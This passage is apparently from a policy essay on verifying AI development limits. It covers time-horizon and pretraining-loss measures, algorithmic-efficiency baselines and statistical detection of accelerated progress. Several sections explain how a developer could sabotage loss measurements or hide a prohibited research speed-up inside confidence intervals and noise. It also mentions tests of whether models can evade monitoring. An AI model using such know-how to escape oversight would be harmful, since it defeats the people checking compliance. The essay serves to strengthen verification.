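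Today's models passed that stretch long ago. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those in the suite should follow a straight line, and a method that assumes one would not reveal a new bend. So a trend break in the time horizon might come from the tasks rather than the models. A verifying body can check for this by plotting the statistical model's ability estimate for each AI, without converting it into human time. When Nguyen and Fithian did so, the rescaled abilities almost exactly matched METR's horizons. This suggests METR's chart is a good record of relative ability, even where its hours and minutes are inaccurate.

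Growth rates should be more reliable than the time horizons themselves. If METR had overestimated every human completion time by a factor of two, every horizon would be double its true length, but the doubling time would be unchanged. In early 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new horizons fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026).

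Figures from inside companies are harder to reconcile with METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google report for internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure these horizons directly. Still, a steady doubling time on tidy software tasks is weak evidence that the ability to do real research is growing equally fast.

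The method has become least precise for the most capable models, which are the ones a monitor most needs to measure. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task suite was nearly saturated. It had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take humans. The interval spans about 3.6 doublings, or two years of progress at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. If a party had secretly doubled its rate of progress for a year, its time horizon would have doubled fewer than two extra times, and measurement error could have hidden the difference.

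METR has since tried to extend the range. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Their update supplements the time horizon with METR's own statistical index, MCI. It also adds open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some capabilities nevertheless continued to improve exponentially.

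Given these results, a monitor has to choose between tasks that a program can check and tasks that require judgement. The first kind are easy to score, but models master them quickly because developers can train on similar tasks in bulk. Tasks that require judgement stay difficult for longer and are closer to a research scientist's work, but people have to grade them, and a party accused of progressing too fast could easily dispute the grades.

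### Pretraining loss

Measuring pretraining loss requires neither graders nor human timings. During pretraining, a model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

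OpenAI puts the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these losses mean the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Small differences in loss can evidently accompany very large differences in ability.

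Pachocki argues that perplexity tracks the main source of progress. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and in Pachocki's view most other AI methods merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a better compressor. If surprising abilities come mainly from better compression, perplexity measures general intelligence regardless of how much of the research AI performs. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. This is an advantage over benchmarks, which can test only for abilities that somebody has thought of. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that loss has also remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

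Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), he also wrote that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A large fall in loss therefore gives a monitor good evidence that a party's models have improved, but a flat curve is not evidence that they haven't.

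Kaplan's first objection explains why. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They measure pretraining loss on the base model, before this stage, so the loss does not register anything that reinforcement learning adds. Nor does letting a model reason step by step lower its perplexity, though it can greatly improve the answers. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's index shows how much this can matter:

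| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. This is a serious gap for a verifying body, since a party could use prohibited AI research to improve reinforcement learning without the improvement showing in its models' losses.

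The second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks changes to training could raise the measured loss at almost no cost and without weakening the model. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same point in a comment on Davidmanheim's post about OpenAI's proposal. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity is harder to game than most plausible measures, but agreed that a developer could easily sabotage its result on a particular text. A developer hiding a violation would have a strong reason to do that, so the reply is reassuring only about developers acting in good faith.

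Third, Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining alone to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. This is mainly an objection to the limit, but it also affects measurement. Parties that know a monitor is tracking their loss have an incentive to seek progress in the later stages of training, so loss becomes less informative as monitors rely on it more.

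Loss figures from different developers are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, and the second appears to be years ahead. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead fixes this, and OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment would be easy. A developer's own curve may need the same correction. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures do not account for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text.

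The choice of test text also affects the measured loss. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Loss on this sample has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. But the sample is small, and a model trained on more code would probably predict it better without improving as much at other things. Anthropic used different text, so only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared.

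### Measuring an unwilling party

To measure loss directly, a verifying body would need the probabilities that a party's base model assigns to a given text, but companies normally sell access only to models that have gone through later training stages. The body would also need to use the same test text for all parties and keep it secret so that nobody could train on it. It would therefore have to run the base model itself or supervise the run, and confirm that the party's finished models came from that base model. A party that allowed this would already have accepted a fairly intrusive inspection.

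Anyone with access to a released model can run benchmarks on it, because they need only the model's answers. A capability index takes the least work, since Ho and colleagues built theirs from scores that already existed. A verifying body dealing with an unwilling party should add unpublished tests, which are much harder to tune for. Measuring a time horizon takes more work, because people have to do the tasks first, but it gives better evidence about the skills used in AI research.

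Kaplan proposes combining loss with an index of finished models' capability, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI accelerates AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures for models that outsiders cannot use. This would suit parties that want to show they comply. If a party refuses auditors, the verifying body has to rely mainly on an index with private tests, which covers only the models the party releases and measures only the ability those models show.

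## The baseline: how fast a compliant party should improve

The baseline combines growth in training compute, which the party reports, with growth in algorithmic efficiency, which the verifying body has to estimate from past models. Published central estimates of efficiency growth range from about twofold to 20-fold a year, with even wider uncertainty intervals.

### Estimating algorithmic progress

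Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the estimate from which most later work starts. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, training data, date and loss on standard texts. They then adapted a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from size and data:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the number of tokens in the training data, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. The law does not include time, so Ho and colleagues added it by assuming that better methods make each parameter and each token a fixed percentage more effective every year. They compared about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that predicted held-out models well.

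In that version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), so efficiency rose 2.7-fold a year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). The estimate covers only pretraining.

The estimate also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If developers with better methods also tend to train larger models, the fit can attribute gains from methods to compute, or the reverse. Ho cites Parker Whitfill's critique that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

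A year later, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, used the capability index instead of loss. In its equation relating capability to training compute, the constant b stands for the quality of a developer's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k), where k is again the index gain from each e-fold increase in compute. At the capability frontier, b rose by about 0.30 index units a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(0.30/0.168), or about six, each year.

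The result depends heavily on which Llama models are used to estimate k. Llama 2 gives a fourfold gain, with a 95% interval from 1 to 10. Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain, with an interval from 7 to 50. Extra compute raised capability much less for Llama 3.1, so more of the observed progress is attributed to methods. A regression on all the models at once also gives a 20-fold gain, with an interval from 7 to 40.

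Ho's best guess is now tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a much lower figure by pooling four estimates, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running models at a fixed level of performance.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
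| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index, mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× (across Llama families) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess, all training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability*, 2026 | Pool of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

Overviews written for policymakers show the same disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60. Each side in a dispute could therefore cite a respectable source for the baseline that suited it.

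Some of the estimates do agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three with halving times between 6 and 8 months: the 2024 study, Amodei's guess of about a fourfold improvement a year, and a study of open-model prices. But the first covers pretraining, the second is an insider's general impression, and the third covers the cost of running a finished model, so the agreement may be partly luck.

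Better statistics would help only a little, because the main problem is a lack of data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and there are almost no public figures for post-training compute. With so few models to compare, a single pair can give an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, or a gain of 5¹² (about 240 million) times in a year. A verifying body with access to declared compute would have much better data than any of these researchers had, though at first it would have few models to work with.

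### When efficiency depends on compute

All these estimates treat better methods as a multiplier that is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing innovations from a small modern transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes tested, including the switch from older designs, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. The 2024 study's trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

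To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and the transformers that replaced them at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. They extrapolated that switching to transformers gave a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. The other scale-dependent change, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, gave a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gain the researchers could reconstruct.

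Much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions may have been a few old ones whose benefits increased as compute grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the error as choosing a reference method that predates an invention, then mistaking the invention's growing advantage over that method for a series of further inventions.

A monitor who subtracts declared compute can then see the kind of false gain that Davidson illustrated with invented figures. Suppose a method's advantage over an older one grows in proportion to compute raised to the power γ. Measured in units of the older method's compute:

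growth in effective compute = (1 + γ) × growth in training compute + growth from new methods

If a monitor subtracts growth in training compute only once, γ times that growth remains in the residual. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so γ was about 0.4. With that γ, a party that triples its compute and changes nothing else would show an unexplained gain of nearly 1.6-fold.

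The false gain disappears if the monitor uses the party's current method as the reference. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer trains the same kind of model every year with more and more compute. Its efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow at all relative to ordinary transformers. A verifying body should therefore convert capability into effective compute with a scaling curve for the methods the party used at the start of the period, which again requires the party's cooperation.

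If an agreement freezes training compute, historical rates of progress instead set the baseline too high. They come from years in which compute grew several-fold annually, so they include gains that a party with frozen compute cannot repeat. The scale-independent part of the reconstructed gain was about 2.6-fold over the 11 years, or 9% a year. Against a baseline of threefold, a project that used prohibited AI research to triple its efficiency on a fixed stock of chips would look normal.

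Nine per cent is probably too low a baseline, though. A new design can bring a large gain at existing compute levels, as the transformer did. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated across four or more orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out improvements in data. Epoch AI suspects these account for much of recent progress, partly because models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. A party that spends heavily on better data can raise its efficiency without more chips or researchers, so a verifying body should also ask how much the party spends on data.

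### How large an unexplained gain must be

Even the 2024 interval, one of the narrower ones, limits when the verifying body can object. Suppose a party declares the same training compute, 10²⁵ FLOP, in two successive years. On the central estimate, its second model should be about as good as one trained with the first year's methods on 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the verifying body cannot rule out any rate within the interval, so it can object only if the gain exceeds the equivalent of a 6.3-fold increase in compute.

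| If the party's true lawful rate is at | the low end | the central estimate | the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time | 14.3 months | 8.4 months | 4.5 months |
| Lawful gain in a year | 1.8× | 2.7× | 6.3× |
| Extra gain it can hide | 3.5× | 2.4× | none |
| Labour speed-up it can hide | 10× | 3.5× | none |

The last row uses the square-root formula for research labour, with experiment compute held fixed. A typical party could make its researchers 3.5 times as productive with prohibited AI and stay within the range. A party with a naturally slow research programme could multiply its researchers' productivity by ten. With Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50, the slow party could hide a speed-up of about 32 times.

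Ho and colleagues estimate that capability at fixed compute rises by 0.1 to 0.5 units a year on the capability index. To exceed that range without adding compute, a party would have to improve by nearly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in one year.

Even these ranges are too narrow for judging an individual party. They are confidence intervals for the average rate across the field, and one developer's results in one year will vary more than that average.

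### AI assistance and hiring in the record

Recent rates of progress partly reflect the help researchers already get from AI. The pooled estimate above assumes that AI supplied only a small share of research input in the years it covers, which is reasonable for data that mostly end in 2023 but much less so for 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates that, since coding agents appeared, each one-unit rise in Epoch's capability index has made AI research about 9% more productive, and that the effect has lately been growing.

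A verifying body could try to remove AI's contribution from the growth rate observed before the ban. If AI multiplies research labour by some factor and experiment compute stays fixed, the square-root formula implies that the logarithmic growth rate without AI would be the observed rate divided by the square root of that factor. Suppose efficiency was rising tenfold a year just before a ban on automation. If AI had made researchers 2.5 times as productive, which is Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic, people alone would have achieved 4.3-fold growth a year. With a true speed-up of 1.5, the figure would be 6.6-fold, and with a speed-up of 4, it would be 3.2-fold. The party itself is the best source for the speed-up, but it benefits from reporting a low one because that raises its baseline.

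The record also reflects a hiring boom. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that, on a steady growth path, the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in research inputs gives the return to research. A monitor can turn this around:

expected efficiency growth = return to research × growth in research inputs

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the return at 1.07 by dividing annual logarithmic growth in efficiency (0.92) by that in staff (0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year). A party that kept hiring at that rate would be expected to improve its efficiency 2.5-fold a year. If its staff grew by only 23% a year, the lowest growth rate cited in the paper, the expected gain would eventually fall to about 25% a year. The expected rate of improvement therefore depends heavily on declared staff numbers. But the return has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and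 the formula describes a long-run rate, so a party that stopped hiring would slow down only gradually.

### Progress under a ban

No one has observed frontier AI research under a ban. Scher guessed how far effort would fall and estimated efficiency gains of 1% to 12% a year, but that assumes efficiency had been tripling. If compute is also frozen and the earlier rate at fixed compute was only 9%, the same fall in effort leaves gains of less than 1% a year. Under a full halt, the difference hardly matters because both baselines are close to zero.

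Compute limits might also make new ideas harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues note that a scale-dependent innovation can look unremarkable, or even harmful, in small experiments. Researchers limited to small experiments would therefore discard some of the ideas that matter most. This would lower the baseline further, but nobody knows by how much.

The effect of a ban on automation alone is harder to predict. Researchers would lose tools they had organised their work around, but keep more compute than any earlier generation had. Companies might hire more people to compensate, or they might find that many of their experiments had become too complicated to run without AI. Research from before 2024 is an imperfect guide because those researchers had never depended on AI.

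### Parties that are catching up

A party behind the frontier can improve faster than the leader by adopting methods that others have already shown to work. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, measured how quickly the training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. For each level on a public index of benchmark scores, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a trend line to them. The median decline was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

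Followers have several advantages. They know that a result is possible, may know how the leader achieved it, and can train on data that a stronger model generates. The last of these, distillation, may break an agreement's rules even though it is not automated research.

The estimate is fragile, since the declines at individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. A commenter objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44-fold and the same median, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Two stronger objections are that later models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks, and that models that reason at length shift some of the compute from training to use. The commenter still expected a roughly 13-fold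 decline over the next year, so Scher and the commenter agreed that a follower's rate is well above threefold a year.

If a follower's efficiency rises 16-fold in a year when the verifying body expects a threefold rise, the unexplained gain is more than fivefold, but catching up with the leader could lawfully account for all of it. The verifying body therefore needs to know how far behind the follower started. If the follower began with a tenth of the leader's efficiency, and the ratio between the two grew fivefold a year in its favor, it would draw level in about 17 months. After that, catching up would no longer explain unusually fast progress, and a follower that overtook the leader without extra compute must have found improvements of its own.

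Developers can differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on one benchmark, accounting for compute, release period and developer. Progress shared by the whole field raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the period, or somewhat more than threefold a year. But some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, mostly when making smaller models. A party that closed a 61-fold gap in one step would appear to have made more than three years of progress.

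### Choosing a comparison

A baseline that used only data from before 2024, to exclude AI assistance, would already have failed. Ho and colleagues found that progress on the capability index sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year for frontier models. The acceleration began several months before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Although people still did most AI research at the time, a monitor using that baseline would have seen the frontier advance at nearly twice the lawful rate.

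A party's own history is a more specific baseline because it reflects that party's methods, staff and habits. Using it removes the effect of lasting differences between developers, but one party releases few comparable models. After accounting for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues still found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. Much of this must come from comparing small or specialised models with general ones, so a monitor who compared only flagship models would see less variation. Even so, an unusually poor model at the start of the record can make ordinary progress afterwards look like a violation. This could happen with Anthropic, whose models improved slowly for a time before late 2025. A party that expects an agreement can also use as much AI assistance as possible beforehand, so that its recorded pace is already high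 when the rules take effect.

Comparing a party with compliant peers avoids several of these problems. The peers work in the same years, read the same papers and lose the same AI tools, so their progress shows how much a ban slows research without anyone having to predict it. If somebody publishes an invention as valuable as the transformer, the peers speed up too, which raises the baseline. Leading developers have also been close enough in capability to compare. In late 2025 the ten best models, from several companies, were within about 0.2 index units of each other, or roughly four months of progress.

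Peers work best in combination with a party's own history. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

unexplained change = change in the party's growth − change in its peers' growth

Suppose that before a ban on automation, a party and its peers all increased their effective compute ninefold each year. After the ban, the peers' rate falls to sixfold, while the party's stays at ninefold with the same growth in compute. The party's progress matches its own history, but it has an unexplained gain of 1.5-fold in a year relative to its peers. The calculation still needs an adjustment for catch-up, and it cannot distinguish a violation from a private discovery by the party's staff.

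The method also works only if the peers comply. If every leading developer secretly uses AI to the same extent, none of them stands out. Some parties would therefore have to accept close inspection, so that the verifying body could use their progress as the baseline for parties it cannot inspect. The verifying body could then check the whole group against pre-2024 rates. If all the peers were improving much faster than people ever had without AI, and no known new invention explained it, the verifying body would have reason to doubt the baseline.

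## How soon a change of pace can be detected, and how often the alarm is false

Even with a good baseline, a verifying body has to decide when a party's faster progress is more than chance. Capability trajectories vary because some models turn out better than expected and every score contains some error. A sensitive rule detects a violation early but also raises false alarms about compliant parties. Waiting for more models reduces those false alarms, but it gives a violator more time to pull ahead.

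### One line or two

The usual test for a trend break fits the scores twice, once with a straight line and once with two lines that meet at a bend. The bent line always fits at least as well, because its two halves can have the same slope. It is therefore evidence of a break only if it improves the fit by more than random variation would produce.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies this test to the ECI. Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, fitted the best pair of lines for each, and chose April 8, 2024, which gave the smallest total squared error. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

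Epoch AI then compared the two versions on two standard measures, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Both measure how badly a line fits and add a penalty for every number the analyst was free to choose, so a lower score is better. A straight line has two such numbers, its height and its slope. The bent version has four, because it adds a second slope and the date of the bend. The bend improved the fit by about 9 points. The penalty for the two extra numbers is 4 points under AIC and, with 17 models, nearly 6 under BIC. The bent version therefore scored better on both, and its lead on BIC corresponds to odds of nearly 6 to 1 in its favor for someone who had considered both versions equally likely.

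The size and date of the change are much less certain. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the models and refitted the lines, 90% of the speed-ups were between 1.3 and 3.1 times, and 90% of the dates were between March 2023 and August 2024. If a ban on automation had taken effect in January 2024, no one could have told from these data whether the acceleration began before or after it.

### Why a few models a year show so little

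An invented example shows how the number of models limits detection. Suppose a party normally gains 15 index points a year and releases a model every three months. Its scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. That is about the measurement error in Epoch AI's scores for the best models of late 2025, so it allows nothing for real differences in quality between models. Suppose also that the verifying body knows the old trend exactly and knows when the pace might have changed. The uncertainty in the new slope is then:

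uncertainty in slope = scatter / √(sum of squared gaps between each release date and the average date)

The table compares an alarm that triggers when the measured slope exceeds 1.5 times the old trend with one that triggers at twice the old trend. "Caught" is the chance of an alarm if the party has doubled its pace.

| Time since the possible change | Models | Uncertainty in slope (points a year) | 1.5× rule: false alarm | 1.5× rule: caught | 2× rule: false alarm | 2× rule: caught |
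|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 11.3 | 25% | 75% | 9% | 50% |
| 6 months | 3 | 5.7 | 9% | 91% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 12 months | 5 | 2.5 | 0.2% | 99.8% | almost 0 | 50% |

Waiting makes the measured slope more accurate because there are more models to include and they span a longer period, so an error of 2 points in one score changes the slope less. But no amount of waiting makes the 2× rule reliable against a party that has exactly doubled its pace, because the measured slope is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. The trigger has to be set lower than the violation it is meant to catch, and lowering it increases false alarms.

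Repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm. If each quarterly check has a 9% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a compliant party has a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

The verifying body will not know when the pace might have changed, and with few models the choice of date can determine how large the change appears. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, discusses the company's estimates from April 2026. Progress on Anthropic's internal index sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the change is dated to Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it is dated one model later, to Opus 4.6. The larger estimate depends almost entirely on the gap between two models released two months apart. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. The essay concludes that Mythos Preview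 was probably an outlier, which was a reasonable reading of one high score.

By November there was more evidence of a lasting change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR had extensive access to the company's internal data, but its range was still nearly as wide as Epoch AI's for 2024.

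### Simulated accelerations

Measuring how long detection takes requires data with a known date of acceleration. Ho and colleagues simulated such data using the method behind the ECI. In their simulation, models' true capability rose at a constant rate until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then at a multiple of that rate. The difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the original rate.

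In Ho and colleagues' example set-up, 600 simulated models appear at random times over ten years, with random error in their capabilities, and each is tested on a randomly chosen quarter of 30 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues dropped scores outside limits such as 5% and 95%, where scores are a poor measure of ability. They then estimated capability from the remaining scores alone, as they would for real models, and fitted two lines to the estimates, mainly those for frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

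They varied the size of the acceleration (2, 4 or 8 times), the noise (from half to four times a baseline level) and the share of models that sped up (25% or 100%). With baseline noise and every model speeding up, they detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months. They were surprised to detect larger accelerations only slightly sooner, possibly because the method needs several new frontier models before it can fit a second line, however steep that line is.

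Noise mattered most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. If the delay grows by the same factor each time the noise doubles, a delay of two to three months at baseline noise would become roughly five to eight months at four times the baseline.

The condition in which only a quarter of the models speed up is the closest to a single violator. Detection was 27% faster when all of them sped up, so if only a minority doubled their pace, detection might take three to four months at baseline noise. An appendix gives the minority as 10% instead of 25%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

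Even this condition makes detection unrealistically easy, because a quarter of 60 simulated models a year is 15, far more frontier models than one developer releases. Epoch AI's real data contain only about four record-setting models a year from the whole industry. A method that concentrates on the frontier can also miss a violator that starts behind the leader, because the violator's models set no records until it overtakes the leader. The verifying body would have to fit lines to each party's models separately, with about as few models as in the invented example.

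The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The two-to-three-month delay is best quoted with this false-alarm rate, because a detector can be fast if it raises alarms easily. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method only to flag cases for further investigation.

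They also call their procedure ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics designed for data that arrive over time. A simple version adds up how far each new model exceeds the expected trend and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The designer sets the limit so that false alarms stay rare over the whole monitoring period, not just at one check. This would control the extra false alarms that repeated checks cause, but it could not make up for having so few models.

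### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues ran the same detector on real scores and found a break in April 2024. The new slope was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of their threshold of 2, so the best-documented acceleration before 2026 would not have set off the alarm. The ratio fell to about 1.7 when they added sparse data from before 2023. The doubling time of METR's time horizons may have shortened from seven months to four, which implies a ratio of 1.75. Epoch AI's own analysis of the time horizons found an acceleration of only 40%, starting in October 2024. Most of these estimates would exceed a threshold of 1.5, but none reaches 2.

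Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, judging eight curves by how well they predicted scores they had not been fitted to. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models, measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. It did this for four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

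Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and to all other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that they gained 14 points a year on the ECI, compared with 6 for other models. But several accelerating curves predicted almost as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

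A single straight line best predicted scores on WeirdML V2. This test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not concentrated on in training. It also had only about twelve months of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect. A verifying body that relied on this benchmark would have seen no acceleration, and could not have told whether progress had failed to accelerate or there was too little data to show that it had.

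The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so the acceleration may have been narrower than it appears from the index. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that the ECI and the time horizon may also share a measurement artefact, in which case their agreement would not independently confirm the acceleration. I think the acceleration was real, because the curves that included it predicted later models better, but a shared artefact that persisted could also explain this.

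*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted METR's time horizons with S-shaped curves, which rise quickly and then level off. It judged the curves by how well they matched scores already in the data, and forecast that progress would plateau in the near future. Capabilities have kept improving since. With so few AI models in the data, a curve that is about to flatten and one that is about to steepen can both fit the past well, so it is important to test a curve's predictions as well as its fit.

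### Proposed numerical triggers

Several companies have chosen levels of acceleration at which they would take further precautions. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the level is two years' worth of normal progress in one year, provided the acceleration is plausibly due to automation. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Under the July 2026 version, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest earlier rate that lasted at least three model generations. The policy has a separate trigger for models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

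OpenAI's trigger is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, looked for a minimum that would fit all three policies and that outsiders could check. They propose progress at five times the trend for at least three months. For each company, they would calculate:

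rate of improvement = (score of the latest frontier model − score of an earlier one) / time between their releases

The two models must be at least three months apart, and the rate must be at least five times that of a fixed earlier period. If this baseline moved forward over time, a steady acceleration would raise it along with the measured rate, and the trigger might never be reached.

Anterola and colleagues tested the rule on Mythos Preview, using scores read from Anthropic's chart. The model scored 161, compared with 145 for Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4. This is well short of the fivefold increase the rule requires, but a rule that required only a doubling for three months would have raised an alarm.

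Both thresholds correspond to one extra year of progress at the trend pace, which a party gains by doubling its pace for a year or by moving five times as fast for three months. But the two are equal only if the acceleration then stops. A party that kept up four times the trend pace for a year would gain three extra years of progress without reaching the fivefold threshold.

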